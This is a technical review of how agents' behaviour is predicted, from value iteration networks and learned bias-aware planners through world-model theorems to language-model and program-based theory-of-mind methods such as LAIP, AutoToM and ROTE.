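The filters are the same at every cell, so they can't represent a move that a wall blocks in one place and not in another. The trained network compensated with rewards that were strongly negative at obstacles, strongly positive at the goal and slightly negative elsewhere. In the small grid, walking through the top wall would be worth 0.9 minus the penalty for entering it, and the detour is worth 0.59, so the network chooses the detour if the penalty is above 0.31.

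### Success on unseen mazes

Tamar and colleagues trained VINs on 5,000 random maps with seven shortest paths each, then tested them on new maps with random obstacles, starts and goals. They compared the VINs with two reactive networks, which contain no planning computation: a standard convolutional network (CNN) and a fully convolutional network (FCN) whose first filters span the whole map. The table gives the share of routes that reached the goal without hitting an obstacle and the share of single actions that differed from the expert's.

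| Map size | VIN | CNN | FCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 99.6% / 0.004 | 97.9% / 0.02 | 97.3% / 0.01 |
| 16 × 16 | 99.3% / 0.05 | 87.6% / 0.10 | 88.3% / 0.07 |
| 28 × 28 | 97.0% / 0.11 | 74.2% / 0.13 | 76.6% / 0.09 |

On the largest maps, the FCN copied the expert's individual actions slightly better than the VIN did, yet it failed to reach the goal in almost a quarter of cases. The VIN departed from the expert's action with probability 0.11. If these departures were independent and any one of them made the route fail, the VIN would complete only about 10% of 20-step routes. Most of its errors must therefore have been harmless, such as taking another route of the same length. Researchers who score a predictor only on the next action could easily miss this difference.

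A deep enough CNN could in principle perform the same sweeps. To test whether sharing filters across layers matters, Tamar and colleagues let each of the K layers learn its own filters. The success rate on 16 × 16 maps fell from 98.2% to 91.9% with a fifth of the training data, and from 99.3% to 95.6% with all of it, so the built-in structure helped more when data were scarce. They also point out that a reactive network could learn the best action for every task if its training data covered all possible configurations, though this is often impractical. That fits the results for ToMnet-G, which handled the kinds of obstacles in its training data but failed on some kinds it had not seen.

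A VIN can also learn what counts as an obstacle. In one experiment, the input was an overhead photograph of Mars and the expert avoided slopes of ten degrees or more. The VIN reached the goal in 84.8% of cases without access to elevation data. A conventional planner using an obstacle detector trained on the true slopes succeeded in 90.3%.

### Limits of the sweeps

Tamar and colleagues set K to 10, 20 and 36 for the three map sizes, so that information from the goal could reach every cell. This is enough for scattered obstacles but not for every maze. A single winding corridor in a 16 × 16 grid can be more than 100 steps long, and 20 sweeps would be too few to plan a route to the goal from most of it. *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (2022) tested VINs with similar values of K on tunnel-shaped mazes and found that they failed to generalise to new mazes. The paper attributes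 this to the small training set of 5 to 40 mazes and to the convoluted maps. The length of the tunnels may also have contributed.

A two-level version needs fewer sweeps. It first plans on a coarse copy of the map, then uses the coarse values to guide planning on the full one. On 28 × 28 maps it used 16 sweeps at each level instead of 36 and succeeded in 98.1% of cases. *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) describes other modules of this kind, which were trained on small maps and generalised to much larger ones.

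The shared filters also cause problems for VINs because they treat every action as possible everywhere, according to *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021). In the paper's experiments, VINs collided with obstacles too often for use on a real robot and sometimes got stuck in places where the values did not favour moving.

The test mazes in these experiments came from the same random generators as the training mazes, so the results show transfer to new layouts of a familiar kind. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) states that planning in a new environment without further training requires observations and local dynamics that resemble those in training. A new wall that looks like the old ones meets this condition, but swapped "left" and "right" buttons don't, because the filters and the final layer still encode what the buttons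 used to do and the map doesn't show the change.

### Learning the agent's planner, biases included

A value iteration network (VIN) trained on shortest paths predicts that an agent will take shortest paths. But people misjudge risks and put off unpleasant work, and a network could learn those habits as part of the planner. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* tried this with a VIN that receives a map and a reward for each cell. Training adjusts the VIN until its actions match the agent's. To infer what a new agent wants, the researchers use the trained VIN for inverse planning, holding it fixed and adjusting the rewards instead.

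Armstrong and Mindermann's result rules out learning the planner without assumptions. The researchers assumed throughout that the agent plans in the same way in similar environments. The agent could still hate what it pursues and plan badly under this assumption, so they tried two ways of excluding that possibility.

- **Some rewards are known.** The VIN first learns the agent's planning from tasks in which the researchers know what the agent wants. It then stays fixed while they infer the rewards in other tasks.
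- **The agent is close to optimal.** The VIN first learns to imitate simulated optimal agents. Starting from there, the researchers adjust the planner and the rewards together until they fit the real agent.

The simulated agents moved on 14 × 14 grids with seven cells that carried a reward or a penalty. One agent was optimal, one looked only a few steps ahead, one underestimated the risk of slipping and one overestimated it. Two others overvalued immediate rewards, and only one of these two agents anticipated its own temptation. Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose actions by the Boltzmann rule. The researchers gave each method 8,000 policies, and the known-reward method also had the rewards for 7,000 of them. They then planned optimally for the inferred rewards and measured the result as a percentage of the best possible score. The table gives averages over the six agents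 without noise and the six with it.

| Planner used to infer the rewards | Agents without noise | Noisy agents | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIN that assumes an optimal agent | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| VIN that assumes a Boltzmann agent | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| VIN that learns the planner, some rewards known | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| VIN that learns the planner, agent near-optimal | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
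| Exact planner | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner had the largest advantage over assuming a wrong one when the agents were noisy and overvalued immediate rewards. With some rewards known, the learned planner scored about 98.5% on these agents, while the VIN that assumed a Boltzmann agent scored about 76%. For agents without noise, assuming optimality worked as well as learning, even when the agent was biased. The researchers suggest this is because an agent that eventually reaches the best location reveals which location is best, and knowing that is enough for a high score.

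The paper concludes that giving up an exact planner loses more performance than learning gains. This is true for the optimal agent, on which the exact planner scored 98.1% and the learned one 86.9%. It isn't true for the noisy agents, on which the exact planner did about half as well as the learned one because its assumption about noise was wrong. An exact planner with the right noise level would probably have done best on those agents, but the experiment didn't include one. It is therefore better to write the planner by hand if its main assumptions about the agent are known to be right, and to learn it otherwise.

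The researchers also moved the walls and measured how often each method predicted the agent's actions. For the optimal agent, the exact planner was right only 25.7% of the time, little better than choosing among the five actions at random. The researchers don't explain this, and note only that high accuracy is hard to reach when several actions are equally good. The planner learned with known rewards was right 62.0% of the time. The best predictor, at 72.4%, was a variant that adjusted planner and rewards together without first imitating optimal agents. Planning for its inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the best possible score, so its planner and rewards predicted actions well together despite misidentifying what the agent wanted. Accurate predictions in a changed layout are therefore weak evidence that a predictor has identified the goal.

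Bias can reveal what an agent wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational agent avoids a hole regardless of what it wants on the other side, while an optimistic agent takes the risk to reach the larger reward. The optimist's choice reveals which reward it prefers, but only to an observer who knows it is optimistic.

### Training on short trips, predicting long ones

A network can also get the benefit of planning without performing any sweeps. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, study policies that receive a goal and choose actions to reach it. They call a policy planning invariant if it takes the same action for a distant goal g as for a waypoint w that a planner would place on the way there:

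π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w), where w = PLAN(s, g)

Suppose that a planning-invariant policy, which takes the same action for a goal as for a waypoint on the shortest route to it, acts optimally from every starting point for every goal less than 10 steps away. A goal 16 steps away has a waypoint 8 steps along the shortest route. The policy acts optimally for that waypoint, so it also acts optimally for the goal. The same reasoning covers every goal less than 20 steps away, then 40, then 80, and so on. Myers and colleagues call this horizon generalisation. They prove that it holds when the planner minimises a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third place is never shorter than the direct distance. The distance may differ by direction, since walking uphill can take longer than walking down. Without planning invariance, horizon generalisation isn't guaranteed,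 because a policy can be optimal up to some distance and fail one step beyond it.

Real networks succeed less often each time the distance to the goal doubles. Myers and colleagues measure this loss by η, the share of the success rate that remains after a doubling. In a simple maze, η was about 0.8 for a network whose structure enforces the triangle inequality and about 0.5 for networks that use an ordinary straight-line distance between learned representations. If both started at 100%, three doublings would leave success rates of 51% and 12.5%. The network with the built-in inequality also had the higher η on a larger maze with a simulated ant and on a simulated humanoid. But no method generalised perfectly when the researchers trained an ant on goals up to 10 metres away and tested it on more distant ones.

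Two conditions limit how useful this is for predicting behaviour. First, the proof requires a policy that already handles nearby goals everywhere, and it excludes places absent from training. A new wall changes which nearby places the agent can reach directly, so distances learned before the wall was built no longer apply. Second, the agent must plan consistently over long distances. Planning invariance would be the wrong assumption for the agent that looks only a few steps ahead, because it heads for a nearby reward without considering the distant one.

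### Competent agents must encode a model of their environment

A VIN contains something like a model of the environment because its designers built one in. Two theorems show that a network without this structure must also encode such a model if it is competent enough.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study agents that must cope with changes to their environment. For example, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment with uncertain effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment. To keep making good decisions under every change of this kind, the doctor must know how treatments, diseases and symptoms affect each other. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent chooses optimally under all local changes to the variables in its environment, its choices determine the causal relations among the variables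 that matter for its objective. If its choices are only nearly optimal, they determine an approximate causal model. The proof covers decisions that don't alter the environment, such as predictions, but not tasks like moving through a maze.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that act step by step in an unchanging environment. The agent receives a goal made up of subgoals, and the number of subgoals it must complete in sequence is the depth n. Its failure rate δ measures how far its chance of success falls below that of the best possible agent. If this limit holds for all goals up to depth n, then anyone who can query the agent's policy can estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

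√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, an agent that is optimal at depth 51 yields an estimate within 0.10 of P. With a failure rate of 0.5, the estimate is still within 0.14.

The proof extracts these probabilities by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose that a lever releases a pellet with probability 0.7, and the agent must commit to getting either more than r pellets in ten pulls, or r or fewer. At r = 6 a competent agent chooses "more", which has a probability of 0.65. At r = 7 it switches, because the probability of "more" is only 0.38. An observer can infer from the switching point that the lever works about seven times in ten.

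Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no such model, and that its policy can be optimal and reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. They tested their method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model was low and shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals. The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and follows a deterministic policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents without these restrictions and shows that competence on a narrower set of goals is enough.

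### What the theorems imply for a predictor

Neither Richens and Everitt nor Richens and colleagues apply their theorems to a network that forecasts another agent's behaviour. The argument below is an inference from their results.

Suppose a decoder receives a goal and always outputs the action a competent agent would take. A body controlled by the decoder would reach its goals as often as the agent does. The 2025 theorem holds for any such policy, however it was trained, so the decoder must encode the dynamics as accurately as the agent's own policy does. If the decoder matches competent agents in many scenes with different walls and dynamics, the same holds for each scene, so it must be able to work out from a scene's description what each action does there.

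The decoder doesn't have to match the agent perfectly. If it differs from the agent on 1% of steps and a goal takes 20 steps, it has an 82% chance of matching the agent on every step. Even if any difference made it miss the goal, it would fail 18% of the time at goals the agent always reaches. Failing that often on every goal would widen the error bound by only about a tenth.

This requirement disappears when the predictor only has to match the agent on familiar goals in familiar scenes. In the small grid, a decoder could store the six correct moves from the start to the goal. Because there is only one route, these moves are correct whether each one always succeeds or fails half the time and leaves the agent in place, so they don't determine the transition probabilities. The decoder would predict the agent perfectly while the wall was there, but if somebody removed the wall, it would still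 predict the old detour.

Predictors that match an agent on many goals in one familiar scene fall between these two cases. They must encode the dynamics of that scene, but they need not encode what would happen if a wall moved. Richens and colleagues similarly conclude that agents need strictly more knowledge to adapt to new environments than to adapt to new goals. A predictor's high accuracy on new goals is therefore weak evidence that it will be accurate with new obstacles.

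A predictor of an agent with mistaken beliefs would encode those beliefs. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent is competent by the standards of its own world model, their method recovers that model instead of the true dynamics. By the same inference, a decoder that matched the behaviour of an agent who underestimates the risk of slipping would have to encode the agent's mistaken probabilities.

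The theorems concern information, and Richens and colleagues stress that the theorems don't show that an agent uses its model to plan. A decoder that has learned how walls work may still predict a poor detour, because finding a route takes further computation, which a VIN does through repeated sweeps.

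## Programs and language-model hypotheses as the hidden variable

Inverse planning needs a list of the agent's possible goals in advance, and a learned planner needs many example maps. Several recent predictors avoid both requirements by using a large language model to write hypotheses about an agent from a description of what it has done. The hypotheses are either sentences, such as "prefers Japanese food", or short computer programs. The predictors then use Bayes' rule to weight the hypotheses by how well they fit the agent's actions, as inverse planning does with goals. The methods differ mainly in how they work out what behaviour a hypothesis implies, a step that inverse planning leaves to its planner.

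### Language models that estimate the likelihoods

Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) present LAIP in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*. This three-step method keeps the Bayesian calculation and uses a language model for everything else.

1. The language model proposes hypotheses about the agent's preferences.
2. At each moment, the language model receives a description of where the agent is and what it can see. For each hypothesis in turn, it estimates how probable each available action would be.
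3. Ordinary arithmetic rescales these estimates to sum to 1 and applies Bayes' rule to the action that the agent took.

Gelpí and colleagues tested LAIP on a simulated building with Chinese, Mexican and Japanese restaurants, adapted from earlier work by Baker and colleagues. The agent starts in Room 1, where it can see only the Chinese restaurant. It walks through Room 2 to Room 3, where it first sees whether the Japanese restaurant is open, then turns back and eats at the Chinese one. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, this walk suggests that the agent likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. If it's open, the same walk doesn't suggest a strong preference.

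The language model GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses, and every method received the same list, each hypothesis with a starting probability of 5%. Before comparing the methods, the researchers chose the one hypothesis that best fits the walk when the restaurant is closed and three that fit it when the restaurant is open. The table gives the final probability of these hypotheses.

| Method | Japanese restaurant closed: Japanese first, then Chinese | Japanese restaurant open: three hypotheses of weak or variable preference |
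|---|---|---|
| LAIP | 48.4% | 41.8% |
| The same steps in a single prompt | 11.9% | 28.6% |
| ReAct | 3.7% | 21.7% |
| Reflexion | 0.3% | 10.4% |
| Direct question | 1.2% | 12.6% |

With the restaurant open, LAIP gave the Japanese-first hypothesis a probability of only 0.3%, so its conclusions from identical walks depended on whether the restaurant was open. ReAct and Reflexion, two general methods for making a language model reason in stages, became more confident that the agent preferred Chinese food, which the agent ended up eating. The single prompt contained instructions for the same reasoning as LAIP but did much worse, so splitting the problem into separate estimates seems to help.

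This is useful evidence about altered scenarios, because earlier studies that Gelpí and colleagues cite found that small changes to such questions can sharply reduce a language model's score. However, the experiment tested only the inference of preferences, not forecasts in a new building, which would depend on the same estimated action probabilities. The prompt listed the rooms, the permitted moves and what the agent could see from where, and the routes were short. In the three-by-three grid from the previous section, the language model would have to recognise that an agent heading for the top right cell must first go down. A planner calculates this detour, whereas LAIP relies on the language model to find it by reasoning.

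### Choosing the mental states automatically

LAIP's designers decided in advance to model preferences and beliefs about restaurants. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates this decision as well. The system answers questions about stories and videos, such as what a character believes or wants.

AutoToM begins with the latest moment in the story and the fewest mental states that could answer the question. A language model proposes a few values for each unknown, such as two possible beliefs, and the system discards the implausible ones. The language model then estimates the separate probabilities that the Bayesian calculation needs, including P(a | b, g), the probability of an action given a belief b and a goal g. The system scores the resulting model M by

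U = −H − α|M|

where H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty, |M| is the number of mental states in the model, and α sets the price of each one. If the score is too low, AutoToM adds another mental state or an earlier moment and tries again.

In one story, a florist sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts to arrange the bouquet. AutoToM's first model includes the state of the roses, what the florist observed and what she believes, but leaves out her action, so it assigns only moderate probability to her believing the roses are fresh. A revised model can include her decision to use them, which is further evidence of that belief.

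The score is higher for a confident answer, whether or not it is right. With two possible answers, a 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.33 and an even split has 0.69, and the formula gives the same credit whichever answer gets the 90%. AutoToM's accuracy therefore depends on the language model's estimates, which Zhang and colleagues report can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar. A planner can distinguish two neighbouring shops by a small difference in route length, but the language model has to judge that difference from a description.

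AutoToM answered 80.9% of questions correctly across five collections, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o, the language model it uses. A version in which the researchers specified the relevant mental states by hand reached 82.7%, so choosing them automatically lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points. An earlier system, BIP-ALM, scored 76.7% on the collection it was built for but 33.9% on another, where AutoToM scored 81.4%. This is good evidence that AutoToM can handle unfamiliar kinds of question. The comparison used language models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones might benefit less from the Bayesian calculation.

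*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) also uses a language model to judge candidate goals, based on an agent's moves in planning problems such as block stacking. In one example of the model's reasoning, it identified the most likely goal after a single action. In another, it tried to shorten the list of candidates but ended up selecting all of them.

### Programs in place of goals

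Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others’ Minds as Code*, question whether a predictor needs goals. They argue that much everyday behaviour follows scripts, such as "wait for the green light, then go", which short programs can describe. Their method, ROTE, treats the unknown program as the hidden variable.

1. A language model receives the agent's observed steps and the current scene. In one version of the method, it first writes a summary of the agent's strategy, its reactions to walls and objects, and any patterns in its movements.
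2. The language model writes a Python program that takes a scene and returns an action. It is asked to treat the agent as a finite state machine, a set of internal states such as "searching" and "carrying" with rules for switching between them. ROTE repeats this until it has 30 programs.
3. Each program λ receives a weight:

 P(λ | past) ∝ P(λ) × ∏ₜ P(aₜ | oₜ, λ)

Here oₜ is what the agent could observe at step t, and the prior P(λ) is the product of the probabilities that the language model gave to each successive piece of the program's text. ROTE then replaces programs that don't run and programs that predict none of the observed actions, with at most two attempts. It runs the remaining programs on the current scene, adds up the weights of the programs that choose each action, and predicts the action with the highest total. To predict further ahead, it runs the same programs again without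 using the language model.

Most of the programs are deterministic, so one odd step would rule out an otherwise accurate program if the other actions had a probability of zero. ROTE therefore allows for noise by giving every action a probability of at least 10⁻⁸. If two programs have the same prior, one that explains every step can still end up 100 million times as probable as one that misses a single step. In the line example with β = 1, one step in the wrong direction changed the odds by a factor of only 7.4.

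The prior matters more when two programs fit equally well. Each extra piece of text multiplies a program's prior by a number below 1, which tends to favour shorter programs. Jha and colleagues found that shorter programs did predict better. But in the line world with A always on the left, only the prior separates "step left" from "find A and step towards it", and the habit, "step left", is shorter. The language model could still favour the second program if its training has made it assign a high probability to agents going to objects.

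The program also has to do the planner's job. In the three-by-three grid, a program that steps towards the goal would keep walking into the wall, while one that includes a search algorithm would find the detour. Python can express both, and which one is used depends on what the language model writes. The example programs that Jha and colleagues print contain no search. One picks up a block if the agent is standing on it, and otherwise moves the agent to a random free cell next to it. It also hard-codes the environment dynamics, so "down" always adds one to the row number. If the buttons' effects changed, this program would still use the old rule when it checked for walls.

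### ROTE's accuracy in familiar settings

The first test environment, Construction, is a ten-by-ten grid with walls and coloured blocks, where an agent can move in four directions, stay put, or pick up and drop blocks. Jha and colleagues wrote ten agents for it. Most follow fixed patterns, such as patrolling the border clockwise, or moving left until they hit a wall and then right until they hit another. Three use the A* search algorithm: one looks for pairs of blue blocks, one carries a green block towards an empty corner, and one visits the corners in turn while avoiding blocks. ROTE had no access to the agents' code.

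The human data came from ten people who each acted out their own interpretation of the same ten scripts, for 30 steps per script. People make mistakes that scripted agents don't, which adds realistic noise. But the players were given routines to follow, so the data provide little evidence of how often people's own behaviour in a new place follows a script.

In the second environment, Partnr, language-model agents do household chores in a simulator with only a partial view of the house. The task was to predict which of 19 tools, such as "Explore", "Navigate" or "Pick", an agent would use next.

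ROTE was compared with AutoToM, direct prompting (asking a language model to predict the action), and a recurrent behaviour-cloning network based on ToMnet's design. The appendix reports scores for the three methods that use a language model. The table gives the share of correct predictions for the standard version of ROTE. In each cell, the first figure is for Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model, and the second is for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which specialises in code.

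| Predicted agents | Direct prompting | AutoToM | ROTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, several steps ahead | 0.34 / 0.31 | 0.20 / 0.00 | 0.48 / 0.48 |
| Human players, several steps ahead | 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.16 / 0.00 | 0.31 / 0.30 |
| Household agents, next tool | 0.17 / 0.11 | 0.05 / 0.00 | 0.44 / 0.54 |

Guessing uniformly at random would score 0.17 in the grid and 0.05 in the household. ROTE therefore does much better than chance, though it still gets most of the human players' actions wrong. It also beat the behaviour-cloning network in every comparison, even though that network had trained on the kind of behaviour it had to predict.

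AutoToM's scores of exactly zero suggest a technical failure, since even random guesses would sometimes be right. It was built around the larger GPT-4o, and the smaller language models in this test may not have produced output it could use. The result is weak evidence against inverse planning in general, because the test included no exact planner with a list of candidate goals.

ROTE's advantage also depends on the language model's ability to write code. With DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a general model the same size as the coding one, ROTE scored only slightly higher than direct prompting in the grid (for scripted agents, 0.31 against 0.27). In the household, ROTE's best score with that model was 0.11, while direct prompting reached 0.33.

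Jha and colleagues also asked 25 people to predict the human players' next moves. They report that ROTE matched people's accuracy but had different strengths. It was better on repetitive rules such as "move up if possible, otherwise down", while people were much better at predicting a clockwise patrol and goal-directed tasks such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The people had also watched three earlier trajectories of the agent, which ROTE had not. This helps to explain their lead on some tasks, but probably not why the lead was concentrated on particular ones. Jha and colleagues suggest that closing the gap may require more capable language models.

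### Reusing the programs in a new environment

The transfer test used the scripted agents. ROTE received 20 steps of an agent's behaviour in one environment, then predicted its next ten actions in a different one without updating the programs or their weights. Its accuracy was lower than in the original environment but still higher than that of all the other methods (p < 0.001).

A program transfers well here because it is a rule that takes the scene as input. "Move left until you hit a wall, then move up" works in any grid. A behaviour-cloning network would have to learn this rule from many grids, and a predictor limited to goals such as "reach the blue block" couldn't express it. ROTE can therefore represent agents that AGENT's inverse planner could not.

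The test still favours programs because every agent was a program of the kind specified in ROTE's prompt, and most of the agents had no destination that could move. An agent that has to find a new route to its goal is harder for a script to predict. Three of the ten agents plan their routes, but the published comparison pools all ten, so it doesn't show whether ROTE predicted these three as well as it predicted the patrolling agents. Jha and colleagues also didn't test the human players in this way.

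They did check whether ROTE was only exploiting repetition. Its accuracy correlated at 0.06 with how often an agent repeated an action and at 0.30 with how often the agent returned to a previous state. They call both values extremely low, which is fair for the first, but the second suggests that ROTE was somewhat better at predicting agents that often returned to previous states.

ROTE is faster than direct prompting and AutoToM when predicting many steps, because they must call the language model at every step. For a single prediction, ROTE is slower than direct prompting because it first has to write and test its programs. Each further prediction then takes very little computation.

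### Household agents and the case for goals

The household results are weaker evidence about goals than they appear. An agent told to put a toy fire truck on a chest and one told to take a plate to the kitchen will both explore, navigate, pick something up, navigate again and place it. Because predictors had to name only the next tool and not the object, they could do well by learning the usual order of the tools. One of the printed household programs predicts "Explore" whenever that tool is available, regardless of the task. Jha and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and explain that some of the other methods required a fixed list of actions.

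Jha and colleagues also varied how strictly the programs had to follow the format of a finite state machine. Strict programs did as well as freer ones on the scripted agents, and a moderate amount of structure worked best for human players. In the household, strict programs did significantly worse, although with Llama they scored highest. Jha and colleagues conclude that inverse planning might suit settings like the household better, because it can handle a wider range of states and tasks. They propose that a future system should choose between scripts and goals depending on the situation.

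Such a system would have to tell whether an agent is following a script or pursuing a goal. Where both explanations fit the observations, it could rely on a language model's prior. The quality of that prior depends on how closely the agent resembles those described in the model's training text.

### Predicting language models from what they believe

Language models increasingly act as agents themselves, so researchers have begun to apply the same methods to them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* gives the conditions for identifying an agent's goal from its behaviour alone. The observer must see everything relevant and be free to design new environments for the agent. The agent must maximise its utility perfectly and generalise perfectly to those environments. According to the paper, these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents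 based on language models.

For prediction, however, a variable that stays stable across situations may be enough. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a single belief, z, can serve as such a variable. The researchers infer z from some of a language model's responses and use it to predict the others. For example, if a model's answers imply that it gives an event a probability of 0.7, it should accept a bet that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if the event happens, but refuse the same bet at 80 cents.

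The first tests predicted responses to new cases, but the predictor had already seen examples of the same kind of decision and could learn how z relates to it. A harder test removed those examples. It covered only families of decisions with stated thresholds or betting odds, where the researchers could specify in advance how z should translate into an action. They inferred z either from other decisions or from the language model's answers about probabilities. The paper reports that more capable language models were more coherent across settings, so predicting them accurately required less information about each setting.

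As in inverse planning, one variable carries over between situations, and a rule supplied by the researchers converts it into behaviour in a new one. But the rule for a bet is a single comparison, far simpler than planning a route, and z represents the language model's beliefs rather than its goals. An agent that books travel or repairs software also has a goal and must choose a long sequence of actions to reach it.

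With language models, unlike pedestrians, observers can also look for evidence inside the network and change its activations. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combines inverse reinforcement learning with probes trained on the network's activations, and intervenes on both the activations and the text that the agent reads. Changing the activations and watching what the agent does next tests whether the agent uses the information that a probe finds.
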